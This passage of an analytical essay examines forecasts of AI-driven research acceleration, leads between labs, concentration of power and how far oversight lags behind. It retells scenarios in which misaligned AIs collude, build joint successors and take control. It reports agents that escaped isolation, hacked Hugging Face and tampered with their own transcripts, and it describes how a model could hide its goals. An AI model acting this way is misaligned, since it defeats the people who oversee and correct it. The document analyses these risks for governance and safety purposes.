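The growth rate of efficiency is the main unknown. Learning it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and it happens in 85% of the fastest fifth. Tadepalli pools four measurements to get his central figure. Dividing each by the growth in staff shows how far apart they are.

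| Measurement of efficiency | Yearly gain | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to pretrain language models to a fixed level | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for image recognition at a fixed level | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Pretraining gains that work at any scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

Three of the measurements are just above the threshold, and the one that excludes gains from larger scale is far below it. Only the first measures the cost of running AI, which determines the size of the AI workforce, and it covers a few models over less than two years.

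Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so it could be too optimistic. It may also be too pessimistic, because it treats better-than-human research taste only as an efficiency gain, whereas in the AI Futures Model taste keeps takeoff going. It also assumes that humans always keep some tasks, so it can't describe what would happen after full automation.

### How close the present loop is

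Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's present contribution is already large enough to sustain acceleration, so they don't need to assume full automation. They divide the loop into three links: from research effort to better algorithms, from better algorithms to more capable AI, and from more capable AI back to research effort. The loop sustains itself if the product of the three links' strengths exceeds 1.

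They set the link from research effort to algorithms at 1, since effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the link from algorithms to capability, they use the relation between compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which implies that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

Those two values produce the 15% threshold. If each point raises research effort by 15%, 4.5 points roughly double it, so the next doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last.

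Their estimate of the present gain, 9% a point, compares two of Anthropic's models. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear gain in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and they attribute to it the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. But the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

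Staff would have needed roughly a tenfold gain to reach the threshold over the same 16 points. They reported a 12-fold gain in October, but that was with a newer model, which had presumably gained more than 16 points.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms are improving, which is also Tadepalli's main unknown. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of that rate. The table shows what their threshold would be under each estimate if research effort still tripled every year.

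| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Needed gain in research productivity per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining at small scale) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. That doesn't mean one has begun, because research effort may be growing faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Including that growth would lower the estimated effect of research effort on algorithmic progress and raise the threshold again.

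The finding that the loop is not yet strong enough is less certain than it sounds. In a METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

Crossing the threshold once would not guarantee that the loop stayed above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will improve some parts of model training much faster than others. Suppose a training method has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI reduces the compute for one of them to almost nothing. The whole method becomes about twice as efficient, then stops improving until AI can also speed up the other step. Some steps can also only improve so much. For example, low-level code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

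A company's income could also keep the loop going. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the AI better still. In a 2026 paper, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek show how to combine several such loops and find that loops too weak to sustain acceleration alone can do so together. They also find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks stayed hard to automate. But loops that involve buying or building chips take much longer than a software loop, so they would not produce a takeoff on AI 2027's schedule.

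### Data

Better algorithms and more compute may not sustain the loop if AI runs short of training data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can write demonstrations, but may struggle to write useful ones for an AI that is already better than they are.

Training models on problems with checkable answers has partly got around this shortage in mathematics and coding, and could do so in AI research. In biology, however, feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. Researchers disagree about how much data has mattered so far. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress is improvement in data, while work by Ho and colleagues suggests that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the same data.

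If data did become scarce, the loop might continue in some fields and stall in others, producing the lopsided progress that Cunningham and colleagues' model allows for. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) similarly argues that even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce an AI that excels at tasks with no clear way to score the results. Software efficiency could therefore explode without producing AI 2027's superintelligence.

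### The time each round takes

Ord's main contribution concerns the generation time, his term for how long the loop takes to go round once. The equations behind *r* treat progress as continuous, as though each small improvement immediately helped to find the next. In practice, a company has to design an improvement and train or adjust a model before it can put the better model to work.

The time each round of improvement takes matters for the most extreme forecasts. With an *r* above 1, the usual equation has AI ability rising to infinity by a particular date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but in the equation, progress gets steeper and steeper as the date approaches. Ord shows that ability can't reach infinity by any date if each round takes a fixed time, however large the improvement in each round, because a finite number of rounds can only add a finite amount. Growth can still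 be faster than exponential.

For the rise to become vertical, the rounds have to shorten quickly. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then, running twice as fast, do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If the rounds shortened more slowly, taking a year, then half a year, a third of a year and a quarter of a year, their total length would grow without limit.

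Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can keep shortening towards zero. Some loops are already fast, such as an agent rewriting the software tools around it, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model takes much longer. Chan and colleagues say the longest training runs take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence on how much this would limit an explosion.

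Their own example shows why it could matter. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. A three-month training run would span more than six doublings, so each new model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before it. A company could avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by using better algorithms to shorten the runs. A 100-fold gain would cut a three-month run to about a day, but the resulting model would be no more capable than the old one.

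If each round has a minimum length, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress would accelerate while automation shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would settle into steady exponential growth at a much higher rate, then eventually level off as AI approached some limit. If so, an estimate of *r* could correctly predict the acceleration but be of little use for predicting when it would end.

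It would also be hard to tell from the early stages which path AI was on. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because whether growth runs away depends on the whole course of the process. If AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would be faster than exponential growth, yet it could continue forever without reaching a vertical rise. He accepts that returns above the threshold are some evidence of an explosion, but very small differences near the threshold lead to very different outcomes. Tadepalli's efficiency ratio of 1.07 is close to the threshold, and its interval, from 0.45 to 2.52, includes values on both sides.

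Ord doesn't think a weaker loop would make the process safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade.

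## What the multipliers imply for rivals' leads and concentration of power

At the ordinary pace of AI research, a company with a three-month lead over its rivals can sell a slightly better product for a while. If AI greatly speeds up the company's research, a three-month lead represents far more progress, and its AI may be able to do things its rivals' AI can't. In AI 2027, this is why a speed-up inside one company raises the question of who controls the world.

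### What a head start is worth

At a multiplier of 2, a lead of three calendar months equals six months of software progress at the human pace. At 25, it equals just over six years, and at 250, more than 60 years.

These figures treat the multiplier as constant and leave out the follower's gains from its own AI. A follower that builds a superhuman AI researcher gets roughly the multiplier that the leader got at the same point, if it has as many chips. If the follower repeats everything the leader did with a constant three-month delay, the gap in progress is whatever the leader achieved in its latest three months. That gap grows while the leader speeds up and shrinks while the leader slows down.

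The table applies this to the multipliers in AI 2027's story, assuming that they rise smoothly between the dates the story gives.

| Date | Leader's multiplier | Multiplier of a follower three months behind | Gap in human-pace progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 10 | 4 | 1.6 years |
| September 2027 | 50 | 10 | 5.7 years |
| December 2027 | 2,000 | 50 | about 90 years |

If the loop fades, however, the lead grows at first and then shrinks. With an *r* of 0.7 and a fixed stock of chips, a company whose research goes ten times faster on the day AI takes it over is 19 months of progress ahead three months later, when the follower automates its own research. The gap is down to 5 months a year after the leader's automation and under 3 months after two years, which is less than the lead before either company automated. The gap also closes if software reaches a ceiling, because the follower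 gets there three months after the leader.

How much a lead matters also depends on the length of the takeoff. In AI 2027 the takeoff lasts nine months, from March to December 2027, so a three-month lead covers a third of it. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of about two years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence and an 80th percentile of around ten years. The same lead would cover an eighth of a two-year takeoff and a fortieth of a ten-year one.

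### How far behind China is in AI 2027

In AI 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in early 2026. OpenBrain's multiplier is only 1.5 at that point, so its lead amounts to at most nine months of human-pace progress. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, from smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. Its government starts merging the country's AI research into one effort led by DeepCent and sends most new chips to a single protected site.

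In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, in February 2027. Someone with an administrator's access, willing or not, lets the attackers copy the 2.5-terabyte file in 25 pieces from 25 servers in less than two hours. China gets a model that tripled OpenBrain's pace without training it, although DeepCent still has to make it run well on its own chips.

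By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AI gives a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. OpenBrain also had a multiplier of 10 in June, which fits the picture of a follower repeating the leader's path. OpenBrain's progress over those two months equals about 33 months of work at human pace. Since early 2026, the calendar lag has shrunk from six months to two, while the gap in research progress has grown from at most nine months to nearly three years. If China had stayed six months behind, DeepCent's multiplier would be between 3 and 4, and the gap would be nearly five years.

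DeepCent can't repeat OpenBrain's path for long, because it has fewer chips. The AI Futures Project puts China at 10% of the world's AI compute by August, OpenBrain at 20%, and all US companies together at 70%. It has DeepCent progressing half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because of this gap in compute. If DeepCent's multiplier stayed at 10, it would need 3.3 months to do the 33 months of work, so its lag would grow from two months to more than three.

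If half the compute gives about half the pace, chips have become nearly the only limit on research, as we would expect from the bottleneck argument once AI labour is abundant. If Erdil and Barnett are right, then, everyone's multiplier would be lower, but a company's share of the world's chips would be its main advantage. A government can restrict or redistribute chips much more easily than ideas.

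OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind. In July 2027 they release models that nearly match what OpenBrain had in January, a lag of about six months, or more than three years of human-pace progress. Their unreleased models may be better. Together they own about two and a half times as much compute as OpenBrain, but they don't pool it. They press the government to slow OpenBrain, but fail because the President is already on its side.

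### Who ends up in control

OpenBrain's safety team wants to shut down Agent-4 in September 2027, when the evidence against it is still circumstantial. The main argument against doing so is that DeepCent is only two months behind. In their summary of the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the company and defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

In the hopeful ending, the committee that oversees OpenBrain votes 6–4 to slow down. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the replacement model, Safer-1, a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. OpenBrain therefore gives up about four years of human-pace progress for each month it uses Safer-1 instead of Agent-4. If DeepCent kept repeating OpenBrain's path, it would reach a multiplier of 25 in October, exceeding Safer-1's.

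In the ending where humans keep control, the President protects OpenBrain's lead by eliminating its American competition, which gives it time for safety work. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders agree in return for concessions, including a part in the project. Officials planning for such a transfer in August estimated that it would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

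In the racing ending, Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own goals. OpenBrain and then the US government rely on these AIs for more and more decisions because they are so capable. In 2028 and 2029, the US and China let AIs run special zones where robots build factories that make more robots. The two countries also make a deal to end the race, under which their AIs design a joint successor. Both countries' AIs are misaligned, and so is the successor, which releases a biological weapon in 2030.

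The hopeful ending contains a similar deal, except that only the Chinese AI is misaligned. Control stays with a small committee of company and government officials, made up of ten people if all of them voted. Lifland said that all the authors would agree that even this version was uncomfortably fast, and that OpenBrain couldn't be confident its safety work had succeeded. The team tried to write a slowdown that would still end well if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

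The United States doesn't use its lead to defeat China outright in either ending of AI 2027. Both countries still have something to bargain with in 2028, even though by then a few months' lead would be worth decades of human research. AI 2027 evidently doesn't assume that a research lead translates directly into victory over a nuclear power that also has advanced AI. In both endings, the first people to lose influence are Americans outside the project, including the rival companies, Congress and the public.

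### Which events depend on a high multiplier

A weak feedback loop would remove some of these events from the story and leave others in place.

| Event in AI 2027 | Multiplier at the time | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| China merges its AI research | 1.5 | Chinese leaders believing that AI will matter strategically |
| China steals Agent-2 | 3 | Weak security, insiders, and a model worth stealing |
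| OpenBrain keeps its best models secret | 3 to 50 | A lead long enough that no rival forces a release |
| Officials treat a two-month lead as possibly decisive | 25 to 50 | A high multiplier that keeps rising |
| OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the research | 50 | AI that is better and much faster than human researchers |
| Rivals have to sell their compute | 20 | Government power, plus a close foreign rival |
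| AIs, or the few people directing them, run the country | 250 and above | Superintelligence, and officials who defer to it |

Countries would have reason to compete for AI chips and steal models even without an intelligence explosion. They already compete for chips, and a model that triples the pace of research would be worth stealing even if it never led to a better one. High multipliers make the race more urgent. At a multiplier of 2, OpenBrain could pause for two months and lose about four months of human-pace progress, which few officials would see as handing control of the future to China. At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain would lose more than eight years of progress in the same pause.

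OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals is an assumption of the story, not a result of the takeoff forecast. Lifland explained that when the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, mostly because it had started using far more compute sooner than the others, so they assumed one company would stay ahead. They had noticed the race getting closer by the time they published, but changing that assumption would have affected the whole story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team could have foreseen it by recognising that compute wouldn't be very concentrated. Kokotajlo also no longer expects one company to lead the way OpenBrain does.

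In a close race, companies would probably release their best models sooner, so the public would know more about what AI could do. Several companies would control different AIs with different instructions, and could act as checks on each other. But they would be racing each other as well as China, which could make them less careful. Some of their AIs might be safe and others not. Lifland pointed to a scenario by Steven Veld, a researcher the team mentored, in which several superhuman AIs compete for control and a misaligned one arranges for China to steal it.

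### Fast progress without a single leader

AI 2027 combines fast progress with one dominant company, so it can't show which of the two produces the concentration of power. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, varies them separately. Its scenarios differ in whether automated research leads to rapid gains or progress levels off into narrower products, and in whether a single actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. There are five scenarios, each with two endings.

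| Scenario | Effect of AI on AI research | Who has the strongest AI | The two endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Small, because data runs short | Many companies and open-source groups | AI becomes an everyday tool, or hackers use freely available agents for a wave of attacks |
| Big AI | 1.5 times faster | Five US companies | European and open alternatives keep the market competitive, or the companies use their position to pressure Europe |
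| Diplomacy | Each model helps train the next | US and Chinese companies under government limits | A treaty licenses a few companies, or the pause gives way to rivalry |
| Arms race | Most software work automated | A secret US project and a Chinese one | War over Taiwan, or a nuclear standoff that leaves three rival blocs |
| Take-off | 3 times faster in 2027, almost fully automated in 2028 | One US and one Chinese company, then anyone with an open version | Prosperity under AI management, or AIs seize control |

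CFG doesn't say which scenario belongs in which combination, but Take-off best fits the fast, decentralised one. FrontierAI in the US and UnboundAI in China automate their research at about the same time. UnboundAI publishes most of its models, partly to prevent American dominance. FrontierAI also publishes a model, by then five months out of date, and two days later UnboundAI releases models that are better at software engineering. When FrontierAI releases a far stronger system in November 2028, UnboundAI follows only two months later with superintelligent agents and lets anyone download the two smaller versions.

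Nobody in Take-off gets the advantage that OpenBrain's backers hope for, and the White House largely gives up on a decisive American lead. But wide access to AI also helps attackers. Terrorists use a copy of a downloadable model with its safeguards removed to design a virus, which they release at an airport. Intelligence agencies detect the plot with more capable, superintelligent AI, and a lockdown limits the deaths to a few.

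Having many AIs doesn't keep humans in charge either. In the worse ending, most of the advanced AIs are misaligned, each with its own goal. Instead of fighting, they secretly negotiate a compromise and build a joint successor to carry it out, much as the American and Chinese AIs do in AI 2027. In the better ending, people are healthy and rich, but AIs make most decisions and no longer act only for human benefit. Competition between companies prevents any one company from taking over, but it does much less to prevent AIs from taking over together.

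In Big AI, AI makes research only 50% faster and never becomes capable of original science, yet five companies end up controlling tools that much of the world can't replace. Their control comes from their chips, cloud services, phone software and customers' data. A weak feedback loop therefore doesn't rule out concentrated economic power, though none of the five companies could take over a government.

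These scenarios are invented, and CFG's method affects what they show. CFG started with the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no conditions and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It left out futures where powerful models are openly available and nobody misuses them on a large scale because misuse is more relevant to policymakers, not because it judged such futures unlikely. That matters to readers who use the scenarios to assess open models. CFG also took advice from Kokotajlo and Lifland, among many others, so its scenarios aren't fully independent of AI 2027.

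CFG discarded scenarios with a US–China arms race unless AI had sped up AI research at least threefold, reasoning that AI wouldn't become a national security priority without such gains. In AI 2027, China begins its national effort at a multiplier of 1.5. That seems more realistic, since governments were restricting chip exports for strategic reasons long before anyone measured a threefold speed-up.

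CFG counts a company as a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead. OpenBrain wouldn't qualify, because it is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, although AI 2027 treats that lead as potentially world-changing. A year is a sensible threshold when AI progresses at its ordinary pace, but at a multiplier of 25, a company makes a year of human-pace progress in about two weeks.

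### How long real leads last

So far no company has kept a lead for long. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading model by about four months.

This is strong evidence against AI 2027's assumption that one company would be clearly ahead in 2025 and 2026. It is much weaker evidence about a fast takeoff, because companies took turns at the top while AI was speeding up research only a little. An index of released models can also miss a company that holds its best work back. Companies at the frontier are often close in ability, so a new release can take first place with a small improvement. The 17 changes in first place therefore don't mean that rivals repeatedly overcame large deficits.

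At a software multiplier of 2.5, which METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies, the four-month gap for open models would be worth about ten months of human-pace progress. At 25, it would be worth more than eight years. At the lower multiplier, a bank or hospital that defends itself with a downloadable model would be fairly well protected against attackers using the newest model. At the higher one, it might not be protected at all.

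Rivals have also caught up partly because researchers change jobs, talk to friends at other companies and publish papers. In CFG's Big AI scenario, companies lure each other's researchers with huge pay packages, and algorithmic secrets spread with them. Automated research would weaken this channel, since a departing employee can reveal little about work that only the AIs understood. Something like this happens in AI 2027, where a spy passes OpenBrain's ideas to Beijing until US agents catch him in August 2027, and DeepCent then has to train its own models. The frequent changes of leader could therefore stop just as the multiplier rose. But if several companies automate research within a few weeks of each other, none would need the others' secrets to keep up.

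Lifland expects leads to become harder to overturn as AI approaches very high capability. Better AI makes each chip more valuable to its owner, so the leader could outbid its rivals for chips. It could also attract the best people and use its AI to lobby the government. He thinks political favour might matter more than technical quality. If a government used one company's AI for everything, that company could probably crush competitors whose AI was almost as good.

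### Checks on power

Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could erode the checks that stop one company or government from dominating everyone else. Forethought describes how this could happen within a country. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can stop an attempt if enough of them refuse, but advanced AI could do their jobs. A president or company chief might order AIs to be loyal to them personally, secretly build that loyalty into systems others rely on, or keep the most capable AI for themselves.

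In AI 2027, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees whom the government considers security risks in May 2027, including some with suspect political views and some sympathetic to AI safety. Losing them slows the company only a little because AI already does so much of the work. An ordinary research company would lose more progress by doing this.

But ordinary checks still work later in the same story. In October, when Agent-4 is making researchers nearly irrelevant, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House drops a plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive after employees protest. The public pressure helps produce the 6–4 vote. These checks don't require anyone to match the AI's research ability, only a few insiders who know what is happening and can still speak to outsiders, so a company's secrecy may matter as much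 as its speed.

Turning a research lead into physical power also takes time. The AIs in AI 2027 are superintelligent by December 2027, yet they spend 2028 and 2029 building robots and factories before they can do without people. A rival a few months behind would have time to reach superintelligence too, unless the leader stopped it first. Lifland thinks the decisive moment comes much earlier, around the end of 2027, when governments and companies already depend on the AIs and no longer want to switch them off. The delay in building factories only helps if some people with power are still making their own decisions.

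The case for diffusion is that it keeps such people in place. Lifland said power would be much better distributed with three leading companies than with one. Rival AIs could also watch for systems that had gone rogue. CFG similarly argues that open-weight models prevent concentration of power, but that they require strong defences against misuse. How well diffusion works depends on whether defenders a few months behind can hold off an attacker at the frontier, which becomes harder as the multiplier rises.

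A proposal from the summer of 2026 would have multiple companies in multiple countries advance AI slowly under a "verified slowdown" agreed by the US and China. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay on the plan, which argues that a longer timeline would reduce several dangers, including the concentration of AI power in a few companies and countries. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, said that developing superintelligence should take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. In AI 2027's hopeful ending, by contrast, the slowdown lasts only two or three months and one company gets its rivals' chips.

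Slowing down wouldn't be enough by itself, as the five dominant companies in CFG's Big AI illustrate, so the essay's requirement for several developers is needed too. The countries would also have to agree while one of them was still ahead. In AI 2027, China wants an arms control treaty in August 2027 because it fears losing the race, but American officials ignore its proposals because most of them would rather try to extend their lead.

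## What the multipliers imply for oversight, law and safety research

A fast feedback loop would be hard to govern even if the company running it had no rivals. Laws, audits and safety studies take weeks to years, and the faster AI research goes, the more it advances before they are finished.

### How far AI gets while a law takes effect

New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework that sets out how they assess and limit severe risks. The state enacted it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). That gap of about a year doesn't include the time legislators spent on the bill.

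Some proposals would work much faster. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require large developers to report every quarter on how far AI has taken over their research. It would also let senior officials halt dangerous work for 72 hours before they had to ask a court for more time. The table shows how many years of human-pace software progress would occur during each process if the multiplier stayed constant.

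| Process | Calendar time | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 5 | Multiplier of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, enactment to effect | about 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 25 years |
| METR's second developer trial, start to publication | 6 months | 1 year | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Wait between quarterly reports | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months | 6 years |
| METR's investigation at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 5 months | 13 months | 5 years |
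| Emergency order before a court must act | 3 days | 6 days | 15 days | 11 weeks |

With hardware improving at its usual rate, the RAISE Act's year would bring 1.5, 3 or 13 years of overall progress.

In AI 2027 the multiplier also keeps rising. A law enacted on the day the superhuman coder arrived, in March 2027, would take effect a few months after superintelligence. Officials would get about three quarterly reports during the takeoff, and the one for the last three months of 2027 would cover roughly 90 years of human-pace progress. In a five-year takeoff, the same law would be in force for the last four years, and officials would get twenty reports. Any five-year period also includes at least one US presidential election and two congressional elections, so voters would have a say during the takeoff.

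A law may not survive after it is enacted. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes a task force that the US Department of Justice set up in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Such a case could easily last longer than the takeoff in AI 2027.

### Secrecy and late warnings in AI 2027

AI 2027's bad ending depends both on fast research and on most people learning about it too late to respond. In January 2027, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public, citing its dangers, but mainly because it wants to focus on its own research. It briefs the government in February. In May, the President's advisers agree that human-level AI is probably close but disagree about the implications. Because nothing so capable is on sale, there are no job losses yet to force a decision.

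In AI 2027, the White House takes the intelligence explosion seriously only in August, when the multiplier reaches 25. Earlier speed-ups of two or three times were easy to dismiss as equivalent to hiring more staff. By the story's multipliers, OpenBrain makes nearly five years of human-pace software progress between the February briefing and August. The public gets a smaller version of Agent-3 in July and learns about Agent-4 from a leak in October.

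Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their best research systems internally first, so they could automate much of their work before any outsider noticed. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the RAISE Act and California's similar law, SB 53, cover models that companies use only internally. But neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research.

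A developer can be slow to learn what its own systems are doing, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. During a week's delay, AI research would make two weeks of ordinary progress at a multiplier of 2, and nearly a year of it at Agent-4's multiplier of 50. IFP notes that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

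A five-year takeoff would remove some of these problems. Officials who needed six months to understand the situation would still have most of the takeoff ahead of them. A company could still hide its best model for a year, but at a multiplier of 2 the hidden lead would be two years of software progress, and rivals would pressure it to release the model. AI would still be hard to supervise. OpenAI lost track of its agents while people still directed its research, so a slow takeoff would mainly give companies more chances to notice and fix such failures.

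### Whether safety research can keep up

AI that speeds up capabilities research could also speed up safety research. The best evidence is Anthropic's experiment with teams of Claude agents, which did far better than two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. If companies could run thousands of such projects at once, a high multiplier would leave less time for safety work but allow more of it to be done each week.

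But people had given those agents a scoring rule, and many safety problems don't have one. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo argued that the most dangerous failures may stay hidden, because an AI that understood its situation and had the wrong goals could behave well until it no longer needed to. Agents that are good at raising a score could therefore achieve an excellent one without fixing the problem.

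Amdahl's law also applies to safety work. Suppose a fifth of it still runs at human speed because people have to read the results, decide what counts as adequate evidence and agree on what to do. Even if AI made the rest instant, safety research could speed up at most fivefold. That might be enough to keep pace with a capabilities multiplier of 5. At a multiplier of 25, each calendar year would bring 25 years of capabilities progress at the pace without AI, but at most five years of safety progress. As with capabilities, AI could loosen this limit by choosing much better experiments, but only if people trusted its choices.

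AI 2027's hopeful ending depends on safety research keeping up. If safety research matched the replacement model's multiplier of 20, the two- or three-month slowdown would yield three to five years' worth of research. At five times human speed, the slowdown would yield 10 to 15 months' worth. Kokotajlo now thinks three months is far too short and that the work would probably take more than a year, because developers may have to stop and redo training runs several times on the way to superintelligence. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade, but thinks a few years is plausible with a billion trustworthy AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people.

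Some defences also require physical work. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to stay roughly level in cybersecurity, where AI can do both. Biology is less balanced. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient.

### AI 2040: a slower path from the same authors

The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Unlike *AI 2027*, the new scenario is a recommendation. In it, the US and China agree to hold back AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

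Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and contributed some of the text of Plan A, describes the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under it, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The team thinks they could find 98.5% of those. The chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect. The governments then raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step, pausing in the mid-2030s when AI is about as good as the best humans. Those AIs work on safety inside guarded data centres. Around 2040, when people are confident that AI is trustworthy, they give it final control over matters such as nuclear weapons.

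Kokotajlo summarises the plan in four principles: buy time, make all AI research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls transparency the main mechanism by which countries would decide on rules. Companies could still look for better algorithms, but they would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. Most further gains would come from adding chips.

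The plan therefore assumes that governments can slow software progress by restricting large experiments, though its authors aren't sure of this. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open research questions published a day after the scenario, includes the question of how much such restrictions would slow software. If they wouldn't slow it much, the authors accept that they may need a different approach, such as limiting the total supply of chips.

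Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. This puts them close to the critics who see experiments as the scarce input. The difficulty for the plan is that the more easily AI labour can replace experiments, the more likely a software-only explosion becomes and the less limits on compute would slow it.

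### The dry tinder problem

The strongest published objection to Plan A is that if one side broke the agreement, its AI research would run on far more chips than it could have used in 2030. Tom Davidson makes this objection in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, comparing the plan to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. Plan A holds back software from about 2030 but lets compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

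Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion five times faster. The table applies that value and both ends of the paper's range to an explosion that would last a year if it happened in 2030.

| Speed-up per tenfold increase in compute | Length if the deal fails in 2033 | Length if it fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 times | 15 days | 14 hours |
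| 8 times | 6 days | 2 hours |

The figures for 2040 are probably too extreme. They extend a rule of thumb over a 10,000-fold change in compute, and, as Ord points out, each round of improvement takes some minimum time, which would prevent an explosion from shrinking to a few hours. Even the 2033 pace would be too fast for any process in the first table except the emergency order.

Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted permission. China's data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement. Davidson doubts that a country could detect cheating and destroy the chips within days, but he worries most that it would choose not to destroy them. By then the threat would also cover chip factories and robots that make up much of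 the economy, and a country that destroyed them would expect to lose its own in return.

Davidson would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. That removes the conditions for a sudden takeoff, but AI that improves by using more compute may be easier to supervise than AI that improves through new designs. Davidson isn't sure this order is safer, but he prefers it because governments could add chips later far more easily than they could destroy them.

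His critique also shows how much the plan's value depends on the multiplier. If an uncontrolled explosion in 2030 would almost certainly have been fatal, a faster one later adds little risk. But if compute bottlenecks would have prevented any software explosion, the plan could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

### Where Plan A is optimistic

Alexander explains that the American government in the scenario makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would, including trying to cheat. Critics have called the scenario an optimistic forecast, and this mix makes it hard for readers to tell what the authors want from what they merely consider realistic. For example, Alexander writes that superintelligence follows soon after the 2040 handover of power only for the sake of the story, and that people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they need that long to be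 sure it is safe.

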